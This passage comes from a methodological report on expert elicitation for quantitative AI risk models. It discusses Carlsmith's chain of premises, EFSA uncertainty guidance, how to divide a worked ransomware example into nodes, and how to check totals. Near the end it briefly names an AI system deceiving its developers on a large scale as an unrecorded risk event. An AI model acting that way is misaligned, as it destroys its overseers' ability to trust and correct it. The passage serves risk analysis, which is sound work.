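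The project tried to find out what experts meant by technical terms before asking them for numbers. Participants sorted cards with the terms on them into groups, added any terms that were missing, and explained their choices aloud. This method reveals differences that a questionnaire would miss, but the project had no settled way to summarize the results. When it described this work, it had tried the method only on its own members.

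The project also recognized that the relevant experts change from one hypothesis to the next. AI safety researchers might be best placed to clarify a disputed concept, while machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists might know more about whether a particular claim is true. Several fields might have to answer the same question, because their different ideas of how things work could lead them to different answers. The most knowledgeable people were often the hardest to recruit. The project considered having specialists explain a mechanism and generalist forecasters estimate its probability, but had not done so.

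### Whether long chains push the answer down

A chain like Carlsmith's faces a standard objection, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance of clearing each one, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

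The method could mislead, though one low forecast about an event that happened doesn't prove it wrong. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later ones should rise. If his chances at six successive hurdles were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% (invented figures), his chance of clearing all six would be 14%. Long chains also have two problems described earlier: estimates for near-certain steps are too cautious, and some routes are missing from the list.

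Carlsmith replies that the danger depends on how people fill in the chain. He makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so a reader who follows the instructions should already have taken the earlier steps into account. The format also allows high probabilities, such as his 95% for the last premise. He treats his total of 5% as a rough, subjective estimate. The problem of other routes remains, because that 5% covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six premises by 2070.

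Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the total a good deal. If Carlsmith had made each of the first five probabilities ten percentage points higher, his total would have been 12% instead of 5%. Few people can distinguish a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these.

A modeler can look for excessive caution by merging premises. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth answers together imply a probability of about 10% that humanity permanently loses power, given that developers can build the systems and have strong incentives to use them. Suppose a reader accepts all three numbers but says 30% when asked for the combined probability directly. Using 30% would make the total about 15%. The reader doesn't yet know which answer is better, but has found a contradiction and knows which part of the argument it affects.

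Listing what must go right, instead of what must go wrong, tends to raise the estimated risk. For example, if safety required five precautions to hold, and each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones had held, all five would hold only 33% of the time (again with invented numbers).

One way to account for routes to harm that the chain omits is to give its estimate only part of the weight. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in which users can combine its result with broader considerations, such as what might happen to humans if they were no longer the most capable species. Suppose a user estimates 5% from the chain and 20% from the broader considerations, and gives the chain three times as much weight. The weighted average is 8.75%. However, the user has little evidence for choosing a weighting of three to one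 over one to one.

The available models don't show that the objection is decisive. The biological estimates were broadly similar whether people multiplied six quantities or judged one outcome, and superforecasters gave low probabilities of AI-caused extinction without using a chain. The choice of respondents seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of steps, since Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for the same six premises and their results differed by far more than those of the two biological methods.

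### Who answered which nodes

| Model | Nodes | Who answered | Basis for the divisions | Reason for this level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Three in the simple example; otherwise varies | One assessor or, preferably, a team | Steps from an AI system to harm | Manageable questions and broad coverage |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Seven phases | Ten offensive-security experts | Order of an attack | Easier estimates, and guidance for defenders |
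| Righetti | Six quantities, four of them for three groups of people | Righetti, then eleven reviewers | Stages from potential attackers to deaths | Transparency, and showing where experts disagree |
| Forecasting Research Institute | One outcome under stated conditions | 46 experts and 22 generalists | None | None in the summary |
| Carlsmith | Six premises | Carlsmith, then his reviewers and superforecasters | Steps of an argument | Showing where readers disagree |

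None of these models divides its nodes among panels from different disciplines, and none of the papers explains why. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI risk model that is divided this way.

Righetti comes closest, because he consulted specialists and then supplied every number himself. This lets one modeler keep the conditions consistent from step to step, and it needs far fewer formal answers than a set of panels. But if the modeler misunderstands a specialist's evidence, the mistake can go straight into the model. The modeler can guard against this by showing each specialist the value based on their evidence and asking whether they would defend it.

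## Choosing the granularity and checking the choice

A modeler dividing an AI risk model among disciplines has no published AI model to copy. The closest official advice comes from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union agency that assesses risks in food and animal feed. Its scientists must state how uncertain each conclusion is, and they choose the level of detail separately for most assessments.

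### EFSA's advice on dividing an assessment

EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance*, a tutorial on the agency's website, lists dividing the analysis into parts as a separate step. Assessors take this step after identifying and ranking the uncertainties and before defining each question precisely. The amount of work should suit the problem and fit the agreed time and resources.

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) describes three levels of detail. Assessors can judge all the uncertainties together, judge the main parts of the assessment separately, or judge every input of a calculation separately. In a study of a chemical, the main parts might be how toxic it is and how much of it people eat. Separating these may be more efficient because they require different expertise.

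Benford and colleagues also expect a calculation to combine large uncertainties more reliably than human judgment does, so they recommend separating the parts with the largest uncertainties and leaving the smaller ones for an overall judgment at the end. Assessors should decide in advance how to combine the parts, preferably with a diagram. The experiments on multiplied estimates support this advice only for some quantities, and a calculation doesn't help if the panels have misunderstood each other's questions.

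The model can be divided more finely than the questions experts answer about its uncertainty. For example, a modeler could calculate ransomware damage from four published figures and then ask one panel how far off the total might be.

EFSA's scientists have divided their work when a single judgment would have covered too much. Their assessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some food packaging, involved a very large number of studies and health effects. According to *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, they judged the uncertainty for each group of related effects separately and combined the results by simulation. In *Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food*, on a family of flame retardants, they started with plausible ranges and used full distributions only when needed.

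### A procedure for AI risk models

The procedure below combines EFSA's advice with the evidence on splitting questions and on boundaries between panels.

1. Start with one coarse question about the final harm. Record the answer, the range and the reasons. This takes little time and gives the modeler an estimate to fall back on.
2. Split a node where two expert communities meet inside it, if someone can describe what passes between them as an observable event or quantity.
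3. Split further only if a trial suggests that the parts give a better estimate, or if someone needs one of the parts to make a decision.
4. Merge two nodes if the interface variable can't carry everything the downstream panel needs to know.
5. Stop when the money, the time or the supply of experts runs out, after setting aside enough of each to check the result.

A single node can require knowledge from two communities, as in this example from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses the claim that a developer would take an AI system offline within a day of the system ceasing to be safe. Judging this claim requires forecasting whether executives would follow the emergency plan, given what they would lose from a shutdown. Engineers know how long a shutdown takes, but they may know no more than anyone else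 about the executives. The modeler can split the node at the order to shut down, which has a specific date and time.

EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) puts wording the question first, then describing the expertise it requires, then choosing the panel. A modeler who can still change the questions may need to repeat these steps.

The third step is to decide which node to split. Suppose the log variances are 0.80 for the number of ransomware groups, 0.40 for attempts per group, 0.16 for the chance of success and 0.08 for the damage per success (invented figures). They add up to 1.44 if the errors are independent. Knowing the chance of success perfectly would remove only 0.16, so splitting the attack into a dozen steps can barely improve the estimate of the total. Murray and colleagues still divide the chance of success more finely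 than anything else, because it has the most information available and shows the most about defenses. That is a good reason if someone has to choose between defenses. A modeler who cares mainly about the total should look first at the number of groups, although splitting it won't help if nobody knows the parts either.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. *The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)’s Approaches to Providing Guidance on Uncertainty* recommends refining an analysis as far as is needed, or as far as time allows, and concentrating on the inputs that affect the result most. An early draft of the guidance included a step for deciding whether to refine further. *Avian influenza* explains that EFSA tried the draft on the question of how wild birds bring in the disease, to see whether the approach was applicable and appropriate. Such a trial can show that assessors can follow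 the steps, but not that stopping at a particular point makes the answer more accurate. SaferAI's rules for when to stop refining also rest on its modelers' judgment.

### Three structures for the ransomware model

Suppose a modeler is choosing between three versions of the ransomware model. In the coarsest, one panel estimates yearly damage directly. In the next, three panels estimate the four factors, with one boundary between the analysts and the testers and another between the testers and the insurers. In the finest, the same three panels split their factors into a total of twelve nodes, which are multiplied to give the damage.

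The numbers in this comparison are invented. On the natural log scale, the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 for the coarse question, 0.6 for each of the four factors and 0.45 for each of the twelve nodes. Two panels never mean quite the same thing by "a successful attack", so each boundary adds an error with a variance of 0.10, which typically changes the total by a factor of about 1.4.

| Structure | Variance with independent errors | Typical miss | Variance if node errors have a correlation of 0.2 |
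|---|---|---|---|
| One coarse question | 2.25 | 4.5 times | 2.25 |
| Four factors, two boundaries | 4 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.64 | 3.6 times | 2.50 |
| Twelve nodes, two boundaries | 12 × 0.2025 + 2 × 0.10 = 2.63 | 5.1 times | 7.98 |

If errors are independent, the four-factor version is the most accurate. The twelve-node version is the least accurate, even though each of its questions is easier than any in the four-factor version. To match the four-factor version, the panels would have to reduce their typical error on each of the twelve nodes from about 57% to about 41%. With five levels of AI capability, they would also have to give 60 answers per round instead of 20.

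The four-factor version is better than the coarse question only if its two boundaries are fairly good. Before counting boundary errors, its variance is 1.44, which leaves a margin of 0.81 for the two boundaries together. It loses its advantage if each boundary adds more than about 0.40, which corresponds to a typical distortion by a factor of 1.9. In the earlier example of skilled attackers, multiplying two averages gave a result that was too low by a factor of 2.5. Squared on the log scale, that error adds about 0.85, so one boundary that bad would exceed the whole margin.

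The last column changes one assumption, giving the errors at different nodes a correlation of 0.2. This makes the coarse question the most accurate. It is more accurate than the four-factor version once the correlation passes about 0.14. Separate panels' errors could easily be that correlated, for example if all the panels overestimate what a new AI system can do.

A modeler can't measure these variances before the outcomes are known, so the calculation is more useful for finding which assumption the choice depends on. In this case, the modeler should spend the next week checking the boundaries and looking for shared errors, since dividing the nodes further would gain little.

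### Between one question and many panels

A mixed panel can answer the coarse question without any boundaries. In the example, it would beat the four-factor version if discussion among the analysts, testers and insurers reduced the variance of their answer from 2.25 to below 1.64. A panel suits steps that share a cause nobody can describe briefly, such as the skill of the attackers. The panel's answer is harder to check, so each member should write down the rough calculation behind it. Outsiders can help by asking the specialists for their reasons, as superforecasters did for Murray and colleagues.

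Specialists can also answer the narrow questions and pass their answers to a generalist, who uses them as evidence for an overall estimate instead of multiplying them. The generalist can then allow for a route missing from the model or for two steps that share a cause. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI forecasting agents. One agent breaks a question into one to five smaller ones. Other agents answer these without knowing the main question, and their answers become additional input for a direct forecast.

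Hiding the main question from the specialists would prevent them from adjusting their answers toward a total they expect. But they still need to know every condition that applies to their own node. The generalist should explain any large departure from what the specialists' answers imply. Otherwise readers can't tell whether she corrected a mistake or ignored the evidence.

When a decision requires detail about one part of the pathway, the modeler can divide that part into fine nodes that a single panel can estimate. For example, the testers could estimate each step of the attack, while the number of attacks and the damage stay coarse. The testers can then check whether the product of their estimates is believable. According to the earlier table of expertise, the modeler would need the responders only for the last step.

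### When nobody can give a probability

When no community has the relevant experience for a node, the modeler can ask for a range, which is sometimes all the decision requires. Suppose nobody can judge the number of attempts per group, but everyone accepts that it is between 10 and 160 a year. With the other factors at their earlier values, yearly damage is between $5 million and $80 million. That range is enough for a regulator who would act only above $100 million, but one who would act above $30 million needs to investigate the number of attempts further.

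Benford and colleagues suggest that very uncertain experts start with the full range from 0% to 100% and remove the parts they don't find credible. If they can't remove any, the assessors should report the question as inconclusive. If the assessors leave some uncertainties out of their numerical estimate, they should describe them without words like "minor" or "negligible", because anyone who can call an uncertainty minor knows something about its size and should include it in the estimate.

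Assessors can combine ranges without knowing how the uncertainties are related. Benford and colleagues give the example of a substance in food. There is less than a 10% chance that the food contains more than 10 milligrams of it per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. The chance that they take in more than 2 milligrams of the substance a day is therefore less than 15%, the sum of the two percentages, whether or not the uncertainties have a common cause.

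This is convenient when two panels can't say how their errors are linked, but the limits become looser with each added node. If each node has a 5% chance of exceeding its stated value, the chance that the product exceeds the product of those values could be as high as 20% with four nodes and 60% with twelve. The method also assumes that each panel answered the right question, so it would not have corrected the error in the skilled-attacker example.

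In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The "belief" that a star will be rolled is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because only one side certainly has a star. The "plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, which is 4/6 because four sides could have one. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

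Besides the usual question about probability, Lohn would ask an expert assessing an AI risk how certain she is that the event will happen and how certain she is that it won't. The remainder is ignorance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a panel answers 10% and 30% for one node, which leaves 60%. The Belief is then 0.1 and the Plausibility 0.7. If the rest of the pathway has a probability of 0.2, and the modeler treats the Belief and Plausibility as limits, the probability of the whole pathway lies between 0.02 and 0.14. Lohn's formula for a single probability divides the evidence for the event by the total evidence for and against it. It gives 0.25 for the node and therefore 0.05 for the pathway, but neither number shows how much the panel doesn't know.

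Lohn warns that the two figures may no longer work as limits after an analyst combines experts who contradict each other. The combined result also depends on what the experts leave unsaid. In his example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. A modeler therefore has to ask the second question rather than guess the missing part.

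Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He also thinks probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are frequent enough to produce statistics. So most nodes in a ransomware model can keep their ordinary probabilities. His questions would be more useful for events without a record, such as an AI system deceiving its developers on a large scale.

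### Signs of a bad cut

A modeler can find many faults by doing a trial run with two or three members of each community before recruiting the full panels. The table lists four signs of such faults and what to do about them.

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Experts answer "it depends" on something upstream | The interface leaves out something they need | Add it to the interface, or merge the nodes |
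| Experts imagine different mechanisms | The question covers several routes, or they read it differently | State the route, split by route with weights, or ask only about the outcome |
| Experts decline to answer or defer to someone else | The node is outside their experience | Give it to another panel, merge it with a node someone can judge, or ask for a range |
| The recomposed total contradicts the experts' direct estimate | A wrong condition, a missing route or a repeated bias | Ask for subtotals to find where the gap arises |

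When an expert says "it depends", the condition matters only if it changes her answer a lot, so the modeler can ask for her answer under each condition. If a tester says 50% for one kind of attacker and 55% for another, the interface can leave out the difference, but it can't if she says 10% and 90%. The answer may also depend on something within the expert's own step, such as how a firm manages its passwords. She can average over firms herself, unless the firms with bad passwords are also easier to attack at the next step.

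When experts assume different mechanisms, the difference is harder to notice because they may never mention it. Suppose one tester gives a 30% chance of obtaining administrator rights, thinking of a software flaw, and another gives 70%, thinking of a stolen password. The average of 50% is right only if attackers use the two routes equally often. If the later steps don't depend on the route, the modeler can ask how often attackers obtain the rights by any means. Murray and colleagues point out that experts answering such a question estimate the same outcome even if they imagine different paths to it. If the route matters later, the modeler has to divide the node by route and find out how common each route is.

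Experts sometimes misread the question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports that only seven experts gave estimates for every task in a study. The organizers then had to remove data from two experts because discussions after the workshop confirmed that both had misinterpreted the question. A modeler could catch this earlier by asking each expert to restate the question before answering it. Benford and colleagues also recommend checking every word of a question for ambiguity.

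Experts can decline to answer only if the questionnaire allows it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over three rounds, included a "Don't know" option on its scales for vulnerability and responsibility. A risk modeler could offer the same option at every node and count how often each community uses it. If most of the insurers choose it for the number of criminal groups, someone else should estimate that node. A low count is weaker evidence that a node suits a community, because overconfident experts will answer anyway. Experts can also defer to a colleague without saying so. If a panel's answers all move to one member's figure after the discussion, the modeler should ask the others what persuaded them.

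### Comparing two totals

Checking for the last sign in the table requires two estimates of the same harm, one from the nodes and one from a direct question about the total. SaferAI also hopes to make this comparison. The direct estimate can come from the same panel if it answers every node, or from a small mixed group if several panels share the nodes.

The order of the questions could affect the result. An expert who has just answered twelve narrow questions may get the total by multiplying those answers, and one who has given a total first may adjust the nodes to fit it. The modeler can ask half the experts for the total first and the other half for the nodes first, leave a few days between the two, and show the recomposed total only after both. The order of the AI capability levels is also worth shuffling. Some participants in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates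 Through Expert Elicitation* felt inclined to raise their probability with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

Suppose the nodes of the ransomware model together give $20 million a year and the direct estimate is $60 million. To find where the gap arises, the modeler also asks the people who gave the direct estimate to estimate the subtotals along the pathway. All the direct answers below are invented.

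| Quantity | From the nodes | Asked directly | Ratio so far | Ratio added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Successful attacks per year | 100 | 270 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Yearly damage | $20 million | $60 million | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the chance of success. The direct answers imply that about 12% of attempts succeed, while the node estimates imply 5%. The modeler can ask in the same way how many of 100 attempts reach each attack step. The direct group may have included stolen passwords, which the model leaves out. If so, the model needs a leak term. Or the testers may have pictured an average attacker at every step, although the later steps mostly involve skilled ones. If neither explanation fits, the direct group may have remembered successful attacks too easily.

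The gap by itself doesn't show which total is wrong, since Henrion and colleagues found errors in both kinds of estimate. A threefold gap is also unsurprising when different people supplied the two totals. Their totals would typically differ by a factor of about seven if their errors were independent and had the variances assumed earlier for the coarse and four-factor versions. When the same person supplied both totals, her views are inconsistent, so it is reasonable to ask her to explain even a smaller gap.

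If nobody can explain why the two totals differ, the modeler can average them on the log scale by multiplying them and taking the square root. For $20 million and $60 million, this gives about $35 million. With the same variances and independent errors, the average has a variance of 0.97 and a typical miss of 2.7 times, compared with 3.6 times for the four-factor version alone. Even if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical miss is 3.3 times, so the direct question can improve the estimate as well as check it.

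The modeler should look for the reason the two totals differ before averaging them, because averaging would keep half of a mistake that someone could have corrected. The modeler should also publish both original totals with the model. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures do not change, its authors should review their estimates. With both totals published, they could also see whether the coarse question or the detailed model had produced the total closer to those figures.
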